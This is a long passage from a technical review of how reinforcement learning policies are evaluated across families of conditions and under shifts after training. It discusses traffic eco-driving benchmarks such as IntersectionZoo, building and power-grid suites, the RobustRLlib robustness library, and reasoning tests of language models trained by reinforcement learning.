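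Keeping the best of several measured scores also overstates performance. Suppose 15 policies all have a true score of 0.80 at an intersection, and the measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest measured score will be about 0.835 on average. To get a fair score, the evaluator has to choose a policy for each intersection using one set of episodes and then test it on new ones. Cho and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both count every target equally, but the average should use the deployment weights.

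## Benchmarks that contain whole families of conditions

All of these methods draw instances from a family that someone must first build in a simulator. One way is to write a program that generates instances from parameter ranges, such as one to three lanes and an inflow of 100 to 600 vehicles an hour. Another is to reconstruct real places from records, as RESCO does for parts of Cologne and Ingolstadt.

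A generator can produce any number of instances, and it lets a tester change one parameter while holding the others fixed. But the designer has to choose each parameter's range and how the parameters combine. If a city's fast roads usually have long stretches between intersections, a generator that draws speed and length independently will produce many short, fast roads, which are rare in that city. Such mistakes change scores. For example, Jayawardana and colleagues note that cutting emissions by controlling vehicle speeds is hard on short lanes, so a family with too many short lanes would make the task look harder than it is.

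Reconstruction keeps the real combinations of conditions. It also supplies rough deployment weights, because common kinds of intersection appear often in the records. But it takes far more work, it cannot include conditions that nobody recorded, and designers still have to fill gaps in the records with assumptions.

### Procgen and CARL

Cobbe and colleagues released Procgen in 2020. It generates levels for 16 video games. A number called a seed determines each level, but neither the agent nor the tester can tell from the seed what features the level will have. Testers can reserve some seeds for testing, but they cannot request a level with particular features, so when a policy fails it is hard to find out which feature caused the failure.

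CARL, which Benjamins and colleagues published in 2022, consists mostly of simple control tasks whose physical context, such as gravity or the length of a pole, the tester can set and show to the agent. A tester can train a policy under normal gravity and test it under stronger gravity, or withhold the gravity value to see whether the policy needs it. The benchmark's realism is limited because the tasks are small and nobody has a distribution of contexts from real use to test against.

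Procgen is still a standard reference. In July 2026, *Building2Building* listed it, but not CARL, among the nine main benchmarks for generalisation, all of which involve games, robots or navigation. Procgen and CARL are both useful for comparing general-purpose algorithms, but a good average score on either is weak evidence of how well an algorithm will do a specific job such as traffic control.

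### Ten reconstructed cities

IntersectionZoo reconstructs 16,334 intersections with traffic lights in ten US cities, from 282 in Salt Lake City to 4,276 in Los Angeles. The other cities are Atlanta, Boston, Chicago, Dallas–Fort Worth, Houston, New York (Manhattan only), San Francisco and Seattle. The benchmark comes from the group behind the Salt Lake City comparison and appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025.

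One traffic benchmark is advertised as having about a million scenarios. Each intersection comes in four seasons, at peak and off-peak hours, with petrol or electric engines, and with five different shares of cars under the agent's control. That makes 80 versions of each intersection, or about 1.3 million in all. The 80 versions share one road layout, so testing on more of them adds little evidence about how the agent would perform on other layouts.

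The documentation gives the origin of each ingredient:

| Feature | Origin |
|---|---|
| Road layout and speed limits | OpenStreetMap |
| Road gradient | US Geological Survey |
| Traffic inflow | Annual average daily counts, with standard conversion rates for peak and off-peak hours |
| Age, type and fuel of vehicles | Databases of MOVES, the US government's emissions simulator |
| Temperature and humidity | US National Centers for Environmental Information |
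| Human driving | A standard model fitted to drone recordings of traffic |
| Arriving traffic | Default neighbouring intersections placed around each one |
| Signal timing | The best fixed-time plan that an exhaustive search could find |

The last two rows are assumptions. Real signals may have worse timings than the best fixed plan, and many respond to vehicle detectors. The agent observes how long the current phase will last and when the light will next turn green. These times are certain under a fixed plan, but a detector-based signal can change them at short notice, so a policy that relies on exact times could do worse at a real intersection than at its reconstruction.

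Some of the data are also missing or wrong, as Jayawardana and colleagues acknowledge. The drone recordings, for example, have no labels for vehicle type. The designers used length to separate cars from larger vehicles, but could not tell trucks from buses, so the two share one model of driver behaviour.

### The driving task and its scoring rule

The agent's task is cooperative eco-driving, which means adjusting the speeds of some vehicles to reduce the emissions of all vehicles. A driver who sees a red light ahead can coast towards it and arrive as it turns green, instead of braking, idling and accelerating again. Cars behind have to slow down too, so a few controlled cars can smooth the traffic around them. The agent sets only the controlled cars' acceleration. A rule-based program handles lane changes, and the model of human driving controls the other vehicles.

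Each controlled vehicle i gets a reward at every step based on

qᵢ = vᵢ + α·1[vᵢ < τ] + β·eᵢ,

where vᵢ is its speed and eᵢ its carbon dioxide emissions. The middle term applies only when the speed is below a threshold τ, so that the vehicle counts as stopped. The weights α and β have to be negative for stopping and emissions to lower the reward. The full reward is

rᵢ = η × (average q over all vehicles) + (1 − η) × qᵢ,

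where η sets how much each vehicle shares in the results of the whole fleet. Without the penalty for stopping, a controlled car could reduce emissions by parking at the start of the road and blocking the cars behind it.

IntersectionZoo counts a policy's emissions benefit at an intersection as zero if throughput, the number of vehicles that cross during an episode, is lower than under human driving. Controlling a whole city's traffic at once is computationally impractical, so the benchmark treats each intersection separately. Without the scoring rule, a policy could look good by holding traffic back and causing queues elsewhere. The rule does not solve the whole problem, because extra throughput can also overload the next intersection. The designers assume that roads have spare capacity, which may not be true at rush hour.

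The main summary score goes further. It looks at each road leading into an intersection and substitutes human driving wherever the policy increases emissions or reduces throughput. If hₐ is the emissions per vehicle on road a under human driving, and eₐ is the figure after any substitution, the score is

100 × (Σ hₐ − Σ eₐ) / Σ hₐ.

Suppose human driving produces 100 units per vehicle on each of two roads, and a policy produces 80 on one and 130 on the other. The policy raises the total from 200 to 210, or by 5%. Replacing the policy's 130 with the human 100 brings the total down to 180, so the score is a 10% benefit. This score is right for an operator who has tested the policy on every road and can turn it off where it fails. It overstates the benefit for an operator who will run the policy everywhere, and it can never be negative.

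The sum also gives a busy road no more weight than a quiet one with the same emissions per vehicle. To estimate a city's total emissions, a user would have to multiply each term by the number of vehicles. The designers recommend publishing a histogram of results by road alongside the average, so readers can see the failures that the substitution hides.

### One policy for a whole city

In all three tests published with the benchmark, each algorithm trains a single policy on many intersections, unlike in the group's earlier study of signals. The policy receives part of the context, such as lane length and speed limit, as input.

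The same-city test uses all 282 intersections in Salt Lake City or all 621 in Atlanta, in summer, with the policy controlling a third of the vehicles. According to IntersectionZoo's *Benchmarking* page, the training and test scenarios are the same. The test therefore shows whether one policy can learn to serve a whole city, but it doesn't measure how the policy performs at intersections it wasn't trained on.

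PPO and DDPG are general-purpose algorithms. MAPPO and MADDPG are their multi-agent versions, in which a central evaluator scores the agents' joint behaviour during training. GCRL uses a network that lets nearby vehicles coordinate explicitly. GLOSA follows a simple rule, already used by some carmakers, of gliding towards a red light, and involves no learning. The table gives the summary score, where human driving scores zero.

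| Method | Salt Lake City | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.0% | 4.47% |
| DDPG | 2.95% | 2.84% |
| GLOSA (simple rule) | 0.95% | 2.30% |
| MAPPO | 0.61% | 1.11% |
| PPO | 0.05% | 0.47% |
| GCRL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Only DDPG beat the simple rule in both cities. MADDPG came first in Atlanta but had no benefit in Salt Lake City, so the best method can differ between cities even when a test covers several hundred intersections. Knowing how common such reversals are would require results from more than two cities.

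The designers used the default settings of a software library, so tuning might have improved the scores. But they also trained each algorithm four times and picked the best policy during evaluation, so the scores may be higher than an average run would produce. The published averages don't include any measure of the spread between runs, so small differences, such as DDPG's lead over GLOSA in Atlanta, are hard to interpret.

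In October 2024, Jayawardana and colleagues wrote that all four algorithms they had tested (PPO, DDPG, MAPPO and GCRL) failed to generalise, with emissions rising or throughput falling on many roads. By the time of the conference, they had added MADDPG, GLOSA and the summary score, and wrote that most methods achieved some benefit but left some instances unsolved. Both descriptions can be true because the score counts each failure as zero, so a policy can fail on many roads and still have a positive score.

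### Unseen combinations and an unseen city

The second test measures whether a policy can handle new combinations of familiar features in generated intersections. During training, the program draws each feature from a wide range but rejects any intersection whose features all fall within narrower ranges. It then tests the policy only on the kind of intersection it rejected.

| Feature | Training | Test |
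|---|---|---|
| Lanes and signal phases | Six combinations | Two of the six |
| Inflow (vehicles per hour) | 100–600 | 400–500 |
| Green and red times (seconds each) | 20–32 | 26–29 |
| Lane length (metres) | 100–775 | 325–500 |
| Speed limit (metres per second) | 16–20 | 17–18 |
| Signal offset (seconds) | 1–3 | 2–3 |

PPO and DDPG, the only algorithms in this test, did worse than human driving in almost all cases, but this is weak evidence about how they handle new combinations of features. If the program draws every feature evenly and independently, only about one intersection in 7,400 falls inside the test ranges. Even if those ranges had not been excluded from training, a run of 5,000 episodes would probably have included at most one or two such intersections. The test ranges also lie well within the training ranges, so a policy that had learned the task should have coped with them.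 Most likely, the policies had not learned to drive well at generated intersections of any kind. Scores on ordinary training intersections would show whether this is true.

For the third test, the designers trained PPO and DDPG in Salt Lake City and ran the frozen policies in Atlanta. Both did poorly, and the designers present the result as a histogram without an average. The DDPG result is more informative, because DDPG had worked moderately well in Salt Lake City, while PPO had achieved almost nothing there. Still, the test covers only one of the 90 possible transfers between ten cities, in one season and with one share of controlled cars.

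Together, the tests show that standard algorithms with default settings do not produce one dependable driving policy for a city. It remains unclear how much of the difficulty comes from variety among intersections and how much from the task itself, which involves many vehicles and limited information. Training separate policies on a sample of the same intersections would help to distinguish the two.

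Jayawardana and colleagues also compare IntersectionZoo with 19 other benchmarks on 11 properties, and only IntersectionZoo gets full marks on all of them. CARL gets full marks on six and Procgen on three. The team chose the properties and awarded the marks themselves, so the comparison is more useful as a list of features than as a ranking. For example, it has no column for agreement with real traffic or for the range of applications, even though Procgen has 16 games and IntersectionZoo has one task. Still, one of the listed features is rare, as only IntersectionZoo and RESCO get full marks for basing their contexts on real data.

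### When the total is the answer

Most benchmarks use the average over a family to compare algorithms, but a government considering a new technology may want to know the total itself. *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024) estimated how far eco-driving could cut emissions at about 6,000 intersections in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Earlier studies, mostly of one or two intersections, had reported savings from 2% to 56%.

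The researchers identified 33 factors that affect the savings. These factors give at least 2³³ combinations, or more than eight billion. With expert advice, the researchers cut these to about a million representative scenarios, for instance by using average seasonal temperatures instead of every temperature.

Training a policy for each scenario was out of the question, and training one policy for all of them was too difficult. They therefore divided the scenarios into 28 groups by lane count, number of signal phases and share of controlled vehicles, and trained two policies for each group. One of the two penalised stopping more heavily. For each scenario, they then tried 14 learned policies as well as ordinary human driving, and kept whichever had the lowest emissions without causing traffic problems. A policy was acceptable only if it met three conditions:

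- Throughput at the intersection did not fall.
- The next intersection had room for any extra traffic.
- Waiting times at the previous intersection did not rise.

If every car took part, emissions at intersections would fall by 11% to 22%, depending on the city. With 10% of cars taking part, the cities would get a quarter to a half of that benefit. These savings are much larger than the 0% to 4.5% in IntersectionZoo's same-city test. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in season, the share of controlled cars and how they calculate the total. But choosing from 14 policies for each scenario probably explains part of the difference, which would fit the earlier finding that a few shared policies can outperform a single one.

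At least 70% of the benefit came from 20% of the intersections. The other 80% therefore had, on average, less than two-fifths of the citywide average benefit, so a study of one randomly chosen intersection would usually underestimate the savings. Which intersections were in the top 20% also changed considerably with the share of controlled cars, and a study of a few intersections could not have revealed this. A city that equipped the intersections that were best when few cars were controlled might later find that it had chosen the wrong ones.

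Jayawardana and colleagues regard their estimate of what eco-driving could achieve as a lower bound, since better policies might succeed where theirs failed. The estimate could also be too high. Choosing the best of 15 options by simulation can favour lucky results. The simulated drivers behave like the drivers in the recordings, but real people may react differently when the car ahead slows down long before a light, and some might overtake it. The researchers say this needs further study with human drivers.

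The national figures are much less certain. The researchers calculate that eco-driving could cut total US carbon dioxide emissions by 1.34% to 2.68%, assuming that the three cities represent the whole country and that 51.9% of vehicle miles occur at intersections with signals. They got this percentage by counting every mile driven on arterial and collector roads, but almost a third of those miles were rural and may have been nowhere near a traffic light. The study's million scenarios cover only the three cities, so they cannot correct an error about roads elsewhere. MIT's announcement of the study, *Eco-driving measures could significantly reduce vehicle emissions* (2025), says that needless idling could account for as much as 15% of emissions from US land transport. That number comes from multiplying the same 51.9% by a high estimate of the savings from earlier studies.

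### Buildings and power grids

Benchmarks in other fields rely less on records of real places. *Building2Building*, a benchmark for controlling heating, ventilation and air conditioning, contains 6,000 simulated buildings. Earlier suites with a fixed number of buildings had between one and about 30. The houses come from a statistical model of homes in Québec. For shops, offices, restaurants and warehouses, a generator takes standard reference designs for 16 North American locations and varies their size, windows, insulation and air leakage within limits that suit the climate.

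The designers made 1,000 buildings of each of six types, regardless of how common each type is. An average over all 6,000 therefore doesn't estimate results for any real city or company, but a user who knew the right proportions could reweight the types.

One of its experiments compares per-instance training with single-policy generalisation by training a separate PPO policy for each of 100 test houses and shared policies on other houses. The separate policies kept close to the target temperature throughout. The shared ones usually did too, but failed badly in a few houses. Giving the shared policy data on each building, including its floor area and year of construction, improved its typical score but did not remove the failures. The comparison favours the separate policies, since each got as much training on one house as a shared policy got on all its houses combined.

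The experiment covered only winter, and a test that leaves out half the year can mislead even if it includes thousands of buildings. In another set of results, PPO was trained separately on eight houses, with a constant target temperature and no charge for energy. It beat a conventional controller in all eight houses during one season and in none during the other. Its median penalty was 0.09 times the conventional controller's in the season when it won and 3.23 times in the other.

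Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with power grid operators to design 39 tasks for *RL2Grid*. In each, an agent has to keep a grid running for a simulated month, in five-minute steps, despite maintenance and, on some grids, sudden line failures. In 32 of the tasks it reroutes power by switching connections. In the other seven it changes the output of power stations and, where available, batteries.

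The 39 tasks use only seven base grids, with 14, 36 or 118 substations. There are many switching tasks because the designers offer several levels of difficulty, each with more possible actions than the last. An agent can therefore do well on many tasks without encountering many grids. Demand and generation vary over time, but these data may not be actual records. The designers describe them as realistic, and software can generate realistic series without copying any recorded month.

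| Benchmark | Layouts | Origin of the layouts | What varies within a layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntersectionZoo | 16,334 intersections | Maps and surveys | Season, hour, engine type, share of controlled cars |
| *Building2Building* | 6,000 buildings | Generated from parameters | Target temperatures, importance of saving energy |
| Marchesini and colleagues | 7 base grids | Models in an operator's simulation software | Demand, generation, maintenance, line failures |

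The grid benchmark has the fewest layouts but tests agents on each one over a month of changing conditions, including breakdowns. IntersectionZoo has over 2,000 times as many layouts but reduces the traffic at each one to a peak average and an off-peak average. A utility that runs one grid may care more about rare events on that grid than about other grids, while a carmaker needs software that works at intersections everywhere.

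*PowerZooJax* (2026), a newer suite of five power-system tasks, combines public data with public or synthetic grid models. Its designers warn that these cannot fully capture a real system with live operational data, and that a strong score does not guarantee safe operation. They hope to get operational data and grid models from the power industry for later versions.

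## Experiments that change the conditions after training

The power-grid tasks include maintenance and line failures, so agents can practise coping with them during training. Operators also need to know how a trained policy behaves in conditions it never practised, such as when a traffic signal's vehicle detectors start to report late. To study such cases, researchers train a policy under normal ("nominal") conditions, freeze it, and then change the conditions by set amounts.

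Let M be the nominal environment and M_δ the same environment after a change of size δ. Researchers measure J(π, M) and J(π, M_δ), the returns of the same policy π before and after the change. Since nothing else differs, any difference beyond random variation comes from the change. Repeating the test with larger values of δ shows how quickly performance falls.

As with the generalisation gap, readers need the raw scores as well as the size of the drop. A policy that drops from 100 to 60 still scores higher under the new conditions than one that drops from 50 to 45.

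Packer et al. and Zhao et al. used early versions of this design to test a few algorithms under a few kinds of change. Later researchers built software that applies many kinds of change to many tasks.

### Two earlier test suites

In *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2021), Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulators, including delays, faulty sensors and safety limits. Their Real-World RL suite, software first described in 2020, reproduces eight of these in simulated control tasks. It leaves out the ninth, the difficulty of explaining a policy's decisions to the people who operate the system.

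Only one of the paper's experiments changes the conditions after training. It trained agents with an algorithm called D4PG under nominal conditions on four tasks, then varied properties such as the length of a pole or the friction of the ground. In many cases the policy failed completely. In most of the other experiments, the agent trains and runs under the same disturbance, because a system that learns in use has no separate training period. An agent that trains with a delay, for example, can learn to allow for it, so those results are evidence about the training method but don't show how well a trained policy survives a change.

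They also tested combinations. They chose disturbances so mild that the agents still came close to their best score when they trained with any one of them, and then applied them all at once. The "easy" combination included delays of three steps in sensing and acting, slight noise, a 1% chance that a sensor sticks or drops out, and small changes to the robot's body. These are D4PG's average scores, out of a maximum of about 1,000:

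| Task | No disturbance | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

An agent can pass tests of each disturbance alone and still do badly when the disturbances occur together, even if it trained with the combination.

*Robust-Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to more than sixty environments, including ones with robots, safety limits or teams of agents. A component called a disruptor changes what the agent observes, the action it takes or the environment itself. The disruptor can act at every step, at fixed intervals, or at random times to imitate accidents. Some disruptors apply random or fixed changes, and others search for the disturbance that does the most damage.

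Gu and colleagues distinguish two ways to use a disruptor. In "in-training" evaluation it acts during both training and testing, and in "post-training" evaluation it acts only during testing. Robotics engineers often use the in-training method to prepare a policy for known differences between a simulator and a real machine. Only the post-training method simulates a change the policy was not prepared for.

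### How RobustRLlib specifies a shift

Many researchers have designed "robust" methods, which are meant to keep working when conditions change, but they have usually tested them on different tasks and different changes. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 of these methods and six standard ones in one library and tests them under common conditions. None of the six earlier libraries and benchmarks it lists had tested more than four robust methods. Some of the 23 methods learn online, by acting in the simulator, and others learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour.

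A test condition has up to seven parts:

- The **source** is the part of the agent's interaction with the environment that changes.
- The **factor** is the exact quantity, such as gravity.
- The **mode** is the type of change, such as random noise or a fixed setting.
- The **magnitude** is the distance from the nominal value.
- The **resampling rule** determines whether the software draws a new value at every step, once per episode or never.
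- The **schedule**, which is optional, determines how the change develops during an episode.
- The **seed** fixes the random draws, so that other researchers can repeat the test exactly.

One condition changes the dynamics of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by reducing its motor strength to 80% of normal for the whole episode. Another weakens the motors gradually, from 100% to 80% over 1,000 steps, as wear might.

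There are six sources. The traffic examples in this table are invented.

| Source | Example from the library | Equivalent for a traffic signal |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Random noise in the sensor readings | Detectors miscount cars |
| Action | A constant error in every motor command | Green lights run slightly longer than the controller asked |
| Dynamics | Weaker motors | Drivers leave longer gaps in the rain |
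| Latency | Commands take effect 8 milliseconds late | Queue counts arrive late |
| Semantics (the scene) | The target is 25 centimetres away from its usual place | Roadworks close a lane |
| Reward or cost | Random errors in the reward | Errors in the measured delay |

Changing the reward after training would have no effect, because a frozen policy no longer uses it. Chen, Hu and colleagues therefore change the reward during training instead and test the resulting policy under nominal conditions.

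The main comparison covers 20 algorithms, six standard and 14 robust. It includes 220 conditions, half for online methods and half for offline ones. The tasks involve walking robots, robot arms and hands, mazes, and vehicles. Another 44 conditions compare the sources separately, and nine more include combinations, for a total of 273.

Each algorithm trains five times on each of six tasks, with a different random seed each time, and every trained policy runs for 20 episodes in each of its task's conditions. Covering all 110 conditions therefore takes 30 training runs and 11,000 test episodes per algorithm. Training five policies for each condition instead would take 550 training runs.

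The researchers put the returns from all the tasks on one linear scale, using two fixed reference returns for each task, as is usual for Atari games. For Hopper, a random policy's return of about −20 scores 0 and an expert's return of about 3,234 scores 100.

Each algorithm uses its own training procedure, and some robust methods deliberately vary the simulator, so not every method trains under nominal conditions. DR-SAC, for example, adds domain randomisation to SAC by drawing the simulator's physical properties at random in each training episode. For the walking robots, it draws gravity, body properties and motor strength from between 90% and 110% of their normal values. The mildest test conditions set one of these properties to 90% or 110%. DR-SAC has therefore already trained in almost the same conditions, and only the stronger changes take it outside its training range.

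### How much the robust methods gain

Chen, Hu and colleagues sorted the conditions into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, these levels raise or lower a property by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. On average, the robust methods outscored the standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 points at the most severe, where both groups scored lower. The robust methods may have kept their relative advantage, because when two scores halve, the gap between them halves too.

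Part of the lead comes from the base algorithms. Most robust methods add something to a standard algorithm, and some standard algorithms are much stronger than others. Comparing a method with its own base algorithm shows more clearly what the addition contributes.

| Type of robust method | Lead over the average standard method | Lead over its own base (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes how the agent learns | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
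| Online, varies the simulator | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Offline, changes how the agent learns | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Offline, alters or adds to the data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

The offline methods that generate possible futures have the largest lead in the middle column. But all three build on IQL, a strong algorithm, and their lead over IQL itself is small enough to be due to chance. The last column leaves out three offline methods that have no matching base, so its third and fourth rows each cover only one method.

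Online methods improved more over their base methods than offline methods did. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that the recorded data offline methods learn from may include few examples of the test conditions. Offline methods also tend to avoid actions that are rare in the data, which could limit how far they can adjust.

Longer training may explain some of the online gains. ATLA and ATLA-SA, two versions of a method that builds on PPO, trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for PPO. The researchers kept these numbers because the inventors of ATLA had used them. Training PPO for five million steps would show how much of the gains comes from the extra training.

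### Intended and measured strengths

Designers usually aim a robust method at one kind of shift. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested whether methods do best on the kind of shift they target. They mainly used 22 conditions on Hopper, which they ran once for online methods and once for offline ones.

Among the online methods, DR-SAC, which is designed for changes in dynamics, did best under changed dynamics and also when actions took effect late. ATLA-SA-PPO is designed for faulty observations and trains against a second program that learns to distort what the agent sees. It did best under both faulty observations and faulty actions. RARL, which trains against a program that pushes the robot around, is also designed for changes in dynamics but did not do best under them. Among the offline methods, the best performer varied with the source of the shift.

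Knowing which shift a method was designed for therefore helps an operator choose, but it is not enough. An operator who expects delays would miss DR-SAC by looking only at methods designed for delays. The best methods may also differ on other tasks, since most of this comparison used a single simulated robot. Chen, Hu and colleagues note that the ranking depends on the task, the mode and the exact disturbance.

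### Combined shifts

The researchers then tested the strongest online method, ATLA-SA-PPO, and the strongest offline one, RORL, under several shifts at once. They based the combinations on two published robotics projects.

The Hopper combination includes changes in friction, mass and motor strength, occasional pushes, noise in the motor commands, and a delay of one or two control steps (8 or 16 milliseconds). Changed dynamics lowered the score more than any other single source. The delay alone reduced it by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. The full combination lowered scores more than any of its parts, and both methods fell below half of their nominal scores.

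They also fell below half on Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target. The software multiplies the mass of the arm's links by a factor between 0.03 and 32, drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale. In about half of the draws, the links have more than 5.6 times or less than 0.17 times their normal mass. A collapse under such extreme changes is weak evidence of how an agent would perform with an arm slightly heavier than its designers thought. The Hopper result is more informative, because the mass there stays between 0.81 and 1.17 times normal.

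The earlier results of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues were in one way more discouraging, because their agents were trained on the combination and still did badly. ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL are newer methods designed for robustness, but neither had been trained on these combinations. The two studies together don't show how well the newer methods would do with that training.

### Success and safety on the drawer task

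A single score may not show how a policy achieves its result. In one of the library's more advanced tasks, a simulated robot arm must pull a drawer open more than 30 centimetres. The robot also incurs a cost related to its joint limits, and an episode is within budget if the total stays below 20. The researchers tested five methods under 14 conditions outside the ranges of simulator settings used in training, such as a heavier cabinet, a more slippery handle or a delay of 50 or 67 milliseconds. They trained each method three times and ran 128 episodes in each condition.

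| Method | Episodes that opened the drawer | Episodes within the cost budget |
|---|---|---|
| DR-PPO | 99.6% | 0% |
| SPiDR-PPO | 99.6% | 84% |

The robot exceeded its budget in every episode with DR-PPO and in about one episode in six with SPiDR-PPO. The two methods would have appeared equal if the test had recorded only whether the drawer opened.

The reason is probably the training objective. SPiDR-PPO trains with a limit on the cost and adds a penalty when the next state is uncertain. DR-PPO trains without considering the cost, so it might exceed the limit even without any shift. Both methods also trained in a varied simulator, unlike most methods in the main comparison.

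A simulated humanoid showed a similar mismatch. When actions took effect 20 to 80 milliseconds late, the two policies with the highest returns stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes.

Chen, Hu and colleagues also tested π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. It had learned from human demonstrations to insert a battery into a computer mouse, so the results are evidence about the effects of shifts, not about reinforcement learning methods. The score compared its movements with those in recorded demonstrations. The model kept 95% of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. The blur altered the images by 13%, while a change in brightness that altered them seven times as much had almost no effect on performance. The size of a change in the input can therefore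 be a poor predictor of how much performance falls.

### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve how language models reason. The model answers a problem and gets a reward if the final result is correct. Developers usually test the model on new problems from the same collection it trained on. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined whether this test can still reveal weaknesses. The paper appeared in the *Findings of the ACL* in July 2026.

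They used two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have about three and seven billion parameters. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to each problem and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. For each benchmark, the researchers trained one copy of the model on the training problems and another, the "oracle", directly on the test problems. The Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is

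OPG = (P_oracle − P_train) / P_oracle,

where P_oracle and P_train are the two copies' accuracies on the test problems. A large gap would mean that it helps a great deal to see the test in advance. These are the results for the 7B model:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training problems | Trained on test problems | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
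| GSM8K (school word problems) | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler (mixed maths problems) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (Spanish medical exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

The gaps for the 3B model ranged from −0.77% to 1.07%. The gaps were also small with another learning algorithm and with another model, Llama-3-8B.

With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, the 7B model's gap was between 5% and 36%. This contrast is hard to interpret because the fine-tuning often made the model worse. On MATH and GSM8K, even the version trained on the test problems scored below the original model. For HeadQA, the paper lists the same scores for the original models and the versions fine-tuned on the test problems, which suggests a copying error.

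Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks cannot reliably measure further progress, but the small gaps do not fully support this. Even the oracle got 57% of the DeepScaler problems wrong, so a better method could still score much higher. The gaps do show that the model did about as well on new problems from the same collection as it would have done after practising on them. Like a test on new mornings at the same intersection, this is not evidence of how well it would perform elsewhere.

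The gap could also be small because both copies had already seen the test problems in earlier training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that such contamination can make reinforcement learning results unreliable, and recommend testing on uncontaminated problems and several families of models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue against this explanation because both copies improved on the original model, but a model can improve even if it has seen some of the problems before.

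A finding from one pairing of model and task may also fail to hold for others. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, 2026) examined several surprising findings about reinforcement learning for language models. Many of them appeared only when the model was already well suited to the task, while standard training worked across settings.

### Changing the problems

Chen, Zhang and colleagues then tested three kinds of shift in the problems: difficulty, subject matter and the rules of mathematics.

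For difficulty, they had another AI model sort MATH problems into five levels and trained a separate copy of each model on each level. The five 7B copies averaged between 78.6% and 80.1% across all levels. On the hardest problems, however, the copy trained on the easiest level scored 52% and the copy trained on the hardest level scored 64%. The researchers argue that averages hide such differences.

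But the 64% is a score on problems the copy had trained on. In a further test on new problems, the researchers kept the version of each copy that did best on that test. The 7B scores on the hardest level were then 50.0% and 52.5%, a difference of one problem if, as the scores suggest, each level had 40 problems. The 3B scores differed more, at 32.5% and 47.5%. The paper also notes that the 7B copy trained on hard problems scored 94.5% on easy ones, while the copy trained on easy problems scored only 52% on hard ones. The original model scored 95.5% on the easy problems and 52% on the hard ones, so these results are not evidence that the two copies learned different things.

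To vary the subject matter, the researchers used software that places problems with similar meanings close together. They trained each model on 2,000 closely related problems out of about 45,000, then tested it on five groups of 80 problems at increasing distances from the training set. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points.

| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
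|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The benefit shrinks steadily with distance for both models, which is good evidence that training helped most on similar problems. The evidence that training hurt performance on the most distant problems is weaker, because 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80.

For the last test, another AI model rewrote problems to include a false rule and require an answer that followed it. For instance, 12 is 2² × 3, so the usual way to count its divisors is to multiply (2 + 1) by (1 + 1), which gives 6. In one rewritten problem, the rule was to add these numbers instead, so the correct answer was 5, but the tested model still answered 6. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on standard problems to 41.2% on rewritten ones, and the 3B model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

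Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 93% of them unambiguous and 95% solvable, so faulty problems probably explain only a small part of the fall in scores. But the researchers report no scores for the original models on the rewritten problems, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning made the models worse at following unfamiliar rules or they were just as bad before it.

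Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models on elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. The top five scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries, four at each of four versions of a question. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the models would probably be more consistent on elementary questions in general.

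### Chosen shifts and their frequency

In all these experiments, designers choose which shifts to test, so they can include only conditions that they think of and that their software can produce. They also have to leave out most combinations. Eight factors, each with a nominal setting and four levels of change, give 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. If a policy fails on one of the chosen conditions, it probably has a weakness, at least in the simulator. If it passes them all, it may still fail on a condition that a directed search or a trial on a physical robot would reveal.

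Labels such as "mild" and "severe" also mean different things in different tests. In the RobustRLlib comparison, the mildest change to motor strength is 10% for Hopper but 60% for an arm that reaches for a target. For the same arm, doubling the motor strength counts as more severe than cutting it to a tenth, because severity is the absolute difference from the normal strength. In the Real-World RL suite, the "easy" humanoid has six to eight times the default joint damping. An average over "mild" conditions therefore mixes small changes with large ones.

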